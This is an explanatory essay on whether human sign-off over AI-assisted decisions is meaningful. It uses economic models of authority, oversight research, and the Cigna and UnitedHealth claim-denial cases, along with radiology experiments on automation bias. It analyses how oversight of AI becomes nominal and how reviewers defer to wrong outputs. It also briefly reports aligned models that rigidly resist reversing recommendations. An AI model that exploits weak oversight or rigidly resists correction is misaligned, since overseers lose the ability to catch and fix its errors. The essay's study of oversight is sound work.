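# Inexperienced staff, AI systems and human sign-off: who really decides, and what makes it safe

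## Who decides and who signs

Human sign-off on AI-assisted work means that a named person must approve a decision that an AI system helped to prepare. It is usually meant to catch the system's mistakes and to make someone answerable for those that get through. It can achieve the second purpose without the first, because a person can be answerable for a decision they had no real chance of changing. This risk is greater when the person running the AI system has little experience of the work.

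In an invented but ordinary case, a junior credit analyst eight months into her job at a regional bank receives a loan application from a bakery. She uploads the bakery's accounts to an AI system, which returns a summary, a risk rating and a draft recommendation to refuse the loan. She reads the draft, fixes a misspelt name and passes the file to her manager, who has forty such files to review that afternoon. He reads the first paragraph, finds it sensible and clicks "approve" on the recommendation, and the bakery receives a refusal with his name at the bottom.

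The analyst is the *operator*, the person who runs the AI system and prepares or takes the decision. The manager is the *signatory*, the person whose approval the bank formally requires. In a small organisation, one person is often both. The refusal is a *consequential decision*, one that can seriously affect someone's health, money, rights or safety, or an organisation's critical systems. Formally, the manager decided, but in practice he read a paragraph, the analyst chose what to upload, and software that neither of them understands produced the rating.

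### Why organisations delegate this way

Cost and speed are much of the reason organisations give work to junior staff and AI systems. A junior analyst earns less than a senior one, and a draft that arrives in a minute saves both of them an afternoon. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI in management decisions, adds that attention is the scarce resource in most organisations. AI systems sort incoming cases, suggest options, summarise long documents and let managers explore trade-offs on demand, which Park argues makes them attractive even when their accuracy is imperfect.

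Another argument for delegation is that experts are scarce. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the labour economist David Autor argues that computers made information easy to get, but information is only an input to decisions. The decisions stayed with doctors, lawyers and other highly trained people, whose services became expensive. He argues that AI differs from earlier software because it learns from examples and can support judgement in individual cases. With that support, people with foundational training could take some of the higher-stakes decisions now reserved for elite experts.

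Autor's precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor credits this mainly to institutional changes made by nurses and doctors, who set up training programmes and a certification regime and fought to change the rules on who may practise what. He sees information technology as a secondary cause.

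Autor presents his argument as a claim about what is attainable, and he denies that AI will generally let untrained people carry out high-stakes tasks. In his example, an experienced medical worker might learn to insert a new type of catheter with AI guidance, but an amateur following instructions would be in trouble as soon as the procedure departed from them. His argument therefore supports the nurse practitioner with a master's degree better than it supports the analyst with eight months' experience.

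Some employers, most clearly PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, plan to give review work to even more junior staff. According to Entrepreneur's *A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring*, PwC's AI assurance leader, Jennifer Kosar, told Business Insider in 2025 that recruits would be "almost instantaneously becoming reviewers and supervisors". Training Journal's *The AI acceleration of careers* quotes her as expecting first-year staff to function more like fourth-years within three years. Fortune (2025) reported, from documents that Business Insider had obtained, that PwC also planned to cut entry-level hiring in the United States by almost a third over three years. These are one firm's plans and provide little evidence of what its recruits can review.

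Accountants used to learn to review by doing the work that AI now does. ICAEW (2026), the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reports a concern that juniors will miss some of that foundational experience. Another ICAEW article includes the view that managers may have to oversee new staff more than before, because those staff have a bigger jump to make. If that is right, part of the money saved on juniors is offset by extra work for the signatory.

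### Kinds of inexperience

Inexperience takes several forms, which need different remedies. A loan analyst who doesn't know lending can't see that a bakery may be sound despite one bad year if it closed for a two-month refit. One who knows lending but not the AI system doesn't know which documents it tends to misread. One who knows both but is new to the bank may not know that its rules let her send a doubtful file to a second reader. A colleague can probably teach her the rules in an afternoon. Learning where the system fails takes practice on cases with known answers, and learning lending takes years.

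Senior staff can also be inexperienced with the AI system. Autor describes an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the doctors. The radiologists' diagnoses did not improve. They often overrode the system's confident predictions, and often gave up their own better judgement when its predictions were uncertain.

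The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the capabilities of leading AI systems "jagged" because the systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, such as counting objects in an image. With a human colleague, it is fairly safe to assume that someone who handles the hard cases will handle the easy ones. An operator who assumes the same of an AI system, after seeing it do well on something difficult, can easily overestimate how well it will do on simpler tasks.

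Still, a lack of knowledge of the field is the hardest gap to close. The term *inexperienced operator* refers to someone who lacks that knowledge and so cannot judge the output unaided, however skilled they are with AI tools.

### Formal and real authority

The gap between signing and deciding is much older than AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard account in economics, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board that top executives may dominate, and those executives often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny.

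Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. At the outset the projects all look alike, and at least one would do so much damage that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The subordinate investigates and, with probability q, learns what every project is worth. The superior investigates too and learns it with probability p. An informed superior picks her favourite project, worth B to her, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes *his* favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is therefore

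pB + (1 − p)qαB − the cost of her own investigation.

The middle term covers the cases where the superior rubber-stamps the proposal. She approves it because she has no better alternative, and a proposal from someone who has looked is worth something to her on average. Suppose p is 20% and q is 90%. Then she holds formal authority in every case but really decides in 20% of them, while the subordinate really decides in 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither has learned anything and no project goes ahead.

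How hard she investigates depends on what she gains by becoming informed. That gain is (1 − αq)B, the value of her best project less what she could expect from approving blindly. She gains half of B if αq is 0.5, but only a twentieth if it is 0.95. So the better and more loyal the subordinate, the less reason she has to check him, and with enough trust she approves without checking at all. Having more subordinates makes it harder to attend to each one, and an urgent decision shortens the investigation. Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run firm keeps its superiors somewhat overloaded, because subordinates who expect their proposals to be approved put more effort into finding things out.

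When the subordinate has an AI system, the important change happens in that 8%. Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who has learned nothing will admit it and recommend doing nothing, since a blind guess could be ruinous for him as well. A proposal that reaches the superior is therefore evidence that somebody understood the matter. This inference fails with an AI system, because an analyst who can't make sense of the bakery's accounts can still submit a complete and fluent recommendation that looks the same as one from an analyst who understood every line.

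When the manager approves, he is then relying on the system's accuracy on files of this kind. If that accuracy is excellent, approving everything may be the best use of his time. But unless someone has measured it, neither he nor the analyst knows. The compensating benefit in the original model, the subordinate's extra effort, also looks doubtful, because an analyst who gets a finished draft in a minute has less reason to investigate.

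This extends the theory by analogy. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the classic work on delegation largely predates modern AI and does not consider organisations in which one of the decision-makers is an AI model. Park extends the theory in a similar way, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

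Park also traces the authority further back, to the vendor. He compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, the fine-tuning by which a vendor steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Across 20 two-option business scenarios, the aligned version was much less able to reverse its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. A bank using a commercial model can rewrite its prompts but cannot redo that training. The scenarios were constructed, and because the training of commercial models is proprietary, Park could only infer the constraint in those models from how rigidly they behaved. Even so, the vendor may hold some of the real authority over the bakery's loan.

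Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates and correcting for proposals that people never submit because they expect a refusal. If a manager overrules nothing in a year, the proposals might be superb or he might not be reading them, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

### What effective oversight requires

A *nominal sign-off* is an approval that is on record but could not, in practice, have changed the outcome. Its opposite is *meaningful oversight*, which is review by someone with the knowledge, information, time and power to detect and correct a wrong output. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate.

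In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy give a fuller account. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace disregards by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options. In an office, the two can be hard to tell apart. If the manager has to file a report each time he overrides the system, he can still override it, but Sterz and colleagues note that people who fear they could not justify an override may let a bad output stand.

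*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. Expertise in the field helps. For example, a physician who knows a disease well is better able to notice a wrong diagnosis. Time also matters, because someone with only a few seconds cannot use what they know.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion undermines it, as does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

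At the bank, the analyst has time to read the bakery's file but doesn't know enough to judge it, while the manager knows enough but doesn't have the time. Neither of them has epistemic access, although the pair looks like one competent reviewer on an organisation chart.

A signatory with enough time can still fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine misses. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias differs from the rubber stamp in Aghion and Tirole's model, where the superior has no information of her own to set against the proposal. A manager shows automation bias if she knows that a bakery has just reopened after a refit, but still accepts a rating in which the closure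 was mistaken for failing sales. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) draws on earlier work by Zerilli and colleagues to observe that automation bias can arise even when a person keeps formal authority.

Reliable systems make the problem worse, because people reasonably turn their attention to other tasks when a system is nearly always right. When nothing bad follows for a while, they slide into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". The order of work also matters, because a reviewer who sees the machine's score first tends to notice the facts that agree with it.

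When oversight fails in this way, someone is still blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who is held responsible for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest operator.

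One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the blame stopped with them, when the designers had built a control room that misled them and the plant's management had tolerated a recurring clog in the pipes for weeks.

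The four conditions help explain what is wrong with this. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On that view, a signatory who lacked one of them was not responsible for failing to stop the error, despite having signed. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than those who had one. This is worrying if the organisation relies on the signature to make people careful.

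### What a review adds

Simple arithmetic gives some idea of how good a review has to be before it is worth having. Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let d be the *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. A reviewer can also reject an output that was right, which is a *false override*. Let f be the share of right outputs that this happens to. If the reviewer corrects every error she catches, and every false override turns a right answer into a wrong one, the share of wrong decisions after review is

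e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

If an AI system has an error rate of 5%, then in 1,000 cases 50 outputs are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer with a detection rate of 20% catches 10 of the 50 errors and misses 40. If she also rejects 1% of the correct outputs, she adds 9.5 wrong decisions. The total is then 49.5 wrong decisions, or 4.95%, so paying for 1,000 reviews saves the bank only half an error.

| AI error rate (e) | Detection rate (d) | False overrides (f) | Wrong after review |
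|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.95% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 3.45% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% | 16.80% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1.49% |

In the last row, the AI system errs in only 1% of cases, and a reviewer who catches half the errors leaves the bank worse off than having no reviewer, because she spoils more right answers than she corrects wrong ones. Review helps only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, so d/f must exceed 19 when the system errs in 5% of cases and 99 when it errs in 1%. A reviewer of fixed skill therefore becomes less useful as AI systems improve, and eventually does harm.

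The formula overstates how much an inexperienced reviewer helps, because it counts every error she catches as corrected. Noticing that something is wrong is easier than knowing the right answer. If she corrects only half of the errors she catches, the 50% detection rate in the table's second row leaves 4.7% of decisions wrong instead of 3.45%.

In another respect it underrates reviewers, because it counts all errors alike. A reviewer who catches only one error in five is still worth having if that error would have ruined somebody. So the figures are best read as a warning against assuming that review necessarily helps. To tell whether its own reviews help, an organisation would need its own values of e, d and f, broken down by how much harm each kind of error does.

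The detection rate also depends on how many cases the reviewer gets. With 200 cases in an eight-hour day and no lunch break, she has 2.4 minutes for each. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with subject expertise only 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers graded by an AI system, which is under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

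Suppose that a proper check of a loan file takes 12 minutes. The reviewer can then check 40 files a day, and she signs the other 160 without a real review. If she picks the 40 at random and never misses an error in them, she catches only a fifth of the day's errors, which is the 20% detection rate from the example. She would do better to choose the riskiest files, and Sterz and colleagues list such preselection among the things that can make oversight more effective. But somebody has to know which files are riskiest, and with a jagged system, files that look easy are not necessarily low-risk.

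## Health insurers' denials signed by doctors in seconds

Health insurers in the United States can refuse to pay for care that they consider not "medically necessary". Many states require a doctor employed by the insurer, usually called a medical director, to review such a claim before the insurer refuses it. A doctor is about as well qualified to do this as anyone the insurer could find, but reports about Cigna and UnitedHealth suggest that this expertise does little for patients if the doctor has no time to use it, or if the staff who prepare the case aren't free to disagree with the software.

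### Cigna's batches

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, was short of vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill for the test, and a medical director signed the denial letter. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that the same medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

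The refusal came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, each with the conditions for which it will pay. Software compares the procedure on a claim with the claim's diagnosis code. If the two match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the software turns the claim down and passes it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors sign these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

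ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures come from internal company records, including a spreadsheet of the number of PxDx cases each medical director had handled. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that these numbers were denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. The article does not explain how the 1.2 seconds was measured, but the denial counts also point to very short reviews. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have left her less than ten seconds for each even if she had done nothing else for forty eight-hour days.

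Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the review comes after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

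At least one internal document is hard to reconcile with the claim about faster payment. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it.

Nobody slowed the doctors down because a proper review of each claim would have used up much of the money saved by denying it. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor read the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the list cost no more than that, so it used to be cheaper to pay for them. PxDx made small claims worth refusing because doctors could sign the denials in almost no time.

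Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, defends it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny. That is a reasonable defence of the list if the list is right, because a doctor adds nothing by reading the file when the diagnosis never justifies the test. But Cigna has not published how often the list is wrong, and two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims reached them without basic information such as the patient's gender.

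Van Terheyden's appeal also shows that a second reviewer can repeat the first reviewer's mistake. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, but van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been medically necessary.

PxDx was a simple rule system that Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier, so it is evidence about sign-off, not about what AI can do. Such a system ought to be easier to oversee than a trained model, since a doctor can read a rule and object to it. The doctors still added little by signing, because they had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it.

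### naviHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth's case concerns patients who leave hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. Many of them have Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans. A company called naviHealth manages this care for several insurers. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in 2020, and it was renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

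Its forecasting tool, nH Predict, uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of 6 million. It then estimates the length of the patient's nursing home stay and their discharge date, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

According to UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators use the nH Predict estimate to plan discharges and to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still necessary. The coordinators are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals who work directly with patients and nursing homes. The company says they may approve more days but may not deny them. If a coordinator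 can't establish that the stay is necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 physician medical directors, and only they can deny cover.

UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". Aaron Albright, a naviHealth spokesperson, told KFF Health News that the company does not use the tool to make coverage decisions and that its predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

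People inside naviHealth gave a different account to reporters at STAT, a health news outlet. *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, reports that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who did not stay close to the predictions faced dismissal. UnitedHealth has not yet answered this at trial.

For one patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours, so the target only makes sense as a total over many patients. If a coordinator has 50 such patients, their predicted stays total 830 days, and 1% of that is 8.3 days. A single patient who needs nine extra days would put her over the limit unless somebody else goes home early. She can depart from the prediction for any one patient, but not often, even if the prediction is often wrong.

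The 16.6-day figure comes from the real case of a patient named Walter, whose records the STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. Two days before the payment denial, a naviHealth medical director asserted that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, citing the 16.6-day prediction. This is one patient of a different insurer, and a doctor can cite a forecast without depending on it. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the claim that the forecast plays no part in denials.

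Much of the company's account and much of STAT's could both be true. A doctor may make every denial but sees only the cases that coordinators refer. A coordinator with a target to meet has a reason to schedule her review near the predicted date and to refer a patient who stays beyond it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the doctor then holds the formal authority, but whoever set the target holds some of the real authority.

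Cigna's doctors lacked time, so longer reviews would have helped them. naviHealth's coordinators may have had enough time and known their patients well, but they lacked the freedom to depart from the prediction. A coordinator who fears for her job can study a file for hours and still refer the patient for denial. Dropping the target would help her, but not a doctor with 121,000 claims to sign. The reported pressure at naviHealth also fell on the people who prepared the decision, so an inspector who interviewed only the signatories could easily have missed it.

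The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff, procedures and software together, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone. A higher denial rate also doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong.

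### What appeals can show

One possible test of the denials is how many the insurer or an outside reviewer reverses on appeal, but few patients appeal. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials. PBS News Hour reported that, across a much wider group of insurers, customers appealed roughly 100,000 of more than 49 million denials in 2021, or about 0.2%.

Suppose that an insurer issues 1,000 denials and receives 50 appeals, the 5% that Cigna expected. Reviewers reverse 32 of them, a reversal rate of 64%. If the reviewers are always right, at least 32 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. The number could also be as high as 982, since only the 18 denials that survived an appeal are known to be right. The true figure depends on who appeals, as these invented cases show:

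| Wrong denials per 1,000 | Appeal rate when the denial is wrong | Appeal rate when it is right | Appeals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 2% | 50 | 64% |
| 640 | 5% | 5% | 50 | 64% |
| 800 | 4% | 9% | 50 | 64% |

The first row seems plausible for routine tests, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal. Van Terheyden was a physician and went on to an external review. The third row might fit nursing homes better, if the patients with the greatest need for further care are also too ill to appeal. Without data on the people who didn't appeal, nobody can tell which row is closer to the truth.

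Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error. A reviewer may reverse a denial because the patient's doctor has sent new records, or uphold one that was wrong, as Cigna's second doctor did with van Terheyden. An insurer can benefit from low appeal rates. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, described the reasoning to ProPublica: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?"

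Reversal rates are more useful for comparisons. If reviewers reverse most appeals over one test on the list and few over the others, somebody should check that test's entry. To learn how many denials are wrong overall, an insurer would need independent doctors to review the full files for a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna had promised in its plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and it argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors control it. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument on 31 March 2025, as Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025). He found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the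 plan's plain language.

The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, where a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so it interprets the plan without deciding what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge PxDx because Cigna had provided evidence that their claims never went through it. He also dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

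The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed one named plaintiff on 12 August, leaving two. Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut, shares witnesses with this one.

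The case against UnitedHealth began in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of it because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws the plaintiffs relied on. Their contract claims survived. UnitedHealth wrote in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must decide whether they did.

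The court's March 2026 order did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. The company also had to produce documents on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, but not the tool's source code. The staff records may show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it.

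In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence about premiums filed with regulators. The plaintiffs opposed the addition in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

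### What the newer rules ask of the clinician

California responded with *California SB 1120* (State of California, 2024), which took effect in January 2025. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may now deny care as medically unnecessary. This person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and a tool that assists in the review may not base its determination solely on a group dataset.

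Cigna has said that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", but it would probably still fall under the law, which covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". PxDx reviews come after treatment, and Yoo and Harned write in *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* that the law appears to cover retrospective reviews. It is more doubtful that the law covers nH Predict, because federal law overrides many state rules for Medicare Advantage.

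SB 1120 sets deadlines for insurers' decisions but no minimum time per case. Insurers have five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one and 30 days for a review after treatment. If enforced, the duty to consider the patient's history would in practice rule out a 1.2-second review. But many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches, and a former executive told ProPublica that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

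The federal government is trying a similar safeguard in traditional Medicare, which has historically required little prior approval. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model runs from 1 January 2026 to the end of 2031, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. In six states, private technology companies use AI to help review selected services before treatment or before payment. A licensed clinician must review a refusal before the company issues it, according to Ensemble's *The WISeR Model*.

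CMS requires these clinicians to apply "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures", as quoted in HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims*. The requirements cover the clinician's licence and method but set no minimum time per case, and it is unclear whether CMS's detailed instructions to the companies do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025) reported that CMS was considering exempting providers from prior authorisation if 90% of their requests passed in a trial period. This could reduce the number of requests and leave more time for each, unless the companies also cut their reviewers.

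WISeR may not last. The GAO, Congress's audit office, has concluded that CMS's notice creating the model is a rule that CMS must submit to Congress. HCC Buddy reports that Congress is moving to repeal it.

A regulator could check the time spent per case without setting a minimum. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and those counts are enough to show that reviews took only a few seconds. They wouldn't show a target like the one reported at naviHealth, so the regulator would also have to ask what happens to staff who disagree with the software.

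## How experience and training affect the detection of AI errors

Cigna's medical directors knew medicine but had no time to apply it. Researchers can use experiments to study reviewers who have enough time but may lack experience. They give every participant the same cases and the same AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and record who notices the errors. Much of this work is in radiology, where it is fairly easy to compare each reading with a known answer.

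### False advice on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images, and gave their own. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) explains that doctors rely on the category to decide what to do next, although it isn't a diagnosis.

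The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the beginners did almost as well as colleagues who averaged more than 15 years of experience, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would have trouble telling these groups apart. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers chose the correct category more than twice as often as the beginners, but were still wrong in over half of these cases. The middle group did only five percentage points better than the beginners, so the benefit of experience may take many years to appear.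 This interpretation is tentative because the most experienced group had only five people.

These rates can go into the earlier error formula, e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f, where d is the share of wrong suggestions that a reader corrects and f is the share of right ones that the reader makes wrong. The next table gives the result for the experiment's AI error rate of 30% and for a better system with an error rate of 5%. The last column gives the AI error rate above which a reader's changes correct more errors than they introduce.

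| Readers | d | f | Wrong after review, e = 30% | Wrong after review, e = 5% | Review helps if e is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 35.7% | 21.5% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28.7% | 19.5% | 28% |

On these numbers, beginners would make a bad system's results worse, and only the most experienced readers would improve them, by about one case in a hundred. With the better system, readers at every level of experience would make the results worse.

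That is probably too pessimistic, because it results mostly from the high values of f. The calculation counts every category except the reference one as wrong, even a neighbouring category that might lead to the same follow-up. The radiologists were also rating images, which is a different task from checking a suggestion and changing it only for good reason. And d and f might change if the AI made fewer mistakes. The differences between the rows are therefore better evidence than the absolute levels.

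*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 cases, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez judges that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening.

### Beginners with and without the AI

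Dratsch and colleagues compared right advice with wrong advice, but not with no advice, so we don't know how many of the 12 cases with wrong AI advice a beginner would have got right alone. If she would have misread most of them anyway, her errors came mainly from a lack of skill at reading mammograms, and the AI did little extra harm.

In another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and in some of the scans the AI marked a harmless feature as one. Without the AI, the beginners and the very experienced readers each called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, and the moderately experienced readers did so in 18. With the AI's false alarms, the count fell to 7 for the beginners and 14 for the moderately experienced,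 but stayed at 19 for the very experienced.

Without AI, the beginners scored as well on these scans as the experienced readers, but they were more likely to abandon a correct reading when the AI contradicted it. A hiring or promotion test of unaided skill could therefore pass someone who will still defer to the AI when it is wrong. But there were only nine readers, and equal scores on a handful of scans don't prove equal skill.

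In the breast-imaging simulation *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on cancers, while advanced residents who had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging kept their accuracy. Even with correct AI guidance, the early-stage residents gave the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers, although they chose the right next step for 92%. They had trouble with the rating itself, which better resistance to AI advice would not have fixed.

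A team led by Orson Xu at Columbia University tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that diagnoses skin conditions and explains its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the results, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. For laypeople, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI's advice was wrong. Medical students, who had far less time in practice, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did.

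Xu argues that experts can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know. For less experienced people, the AI's explanation "itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". The loan analyst is in that position when her only account of the bakery's cash flow is the AI's fluent paragraph.

The laypeople's figures also show why an organisation might give them AI advice anyway. If both changes are in percentage points, laypeople gain on average whenever the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, and their average gain is about 11 points when it is right 95% of the time. They are still badly placed to notice the errors that remain.

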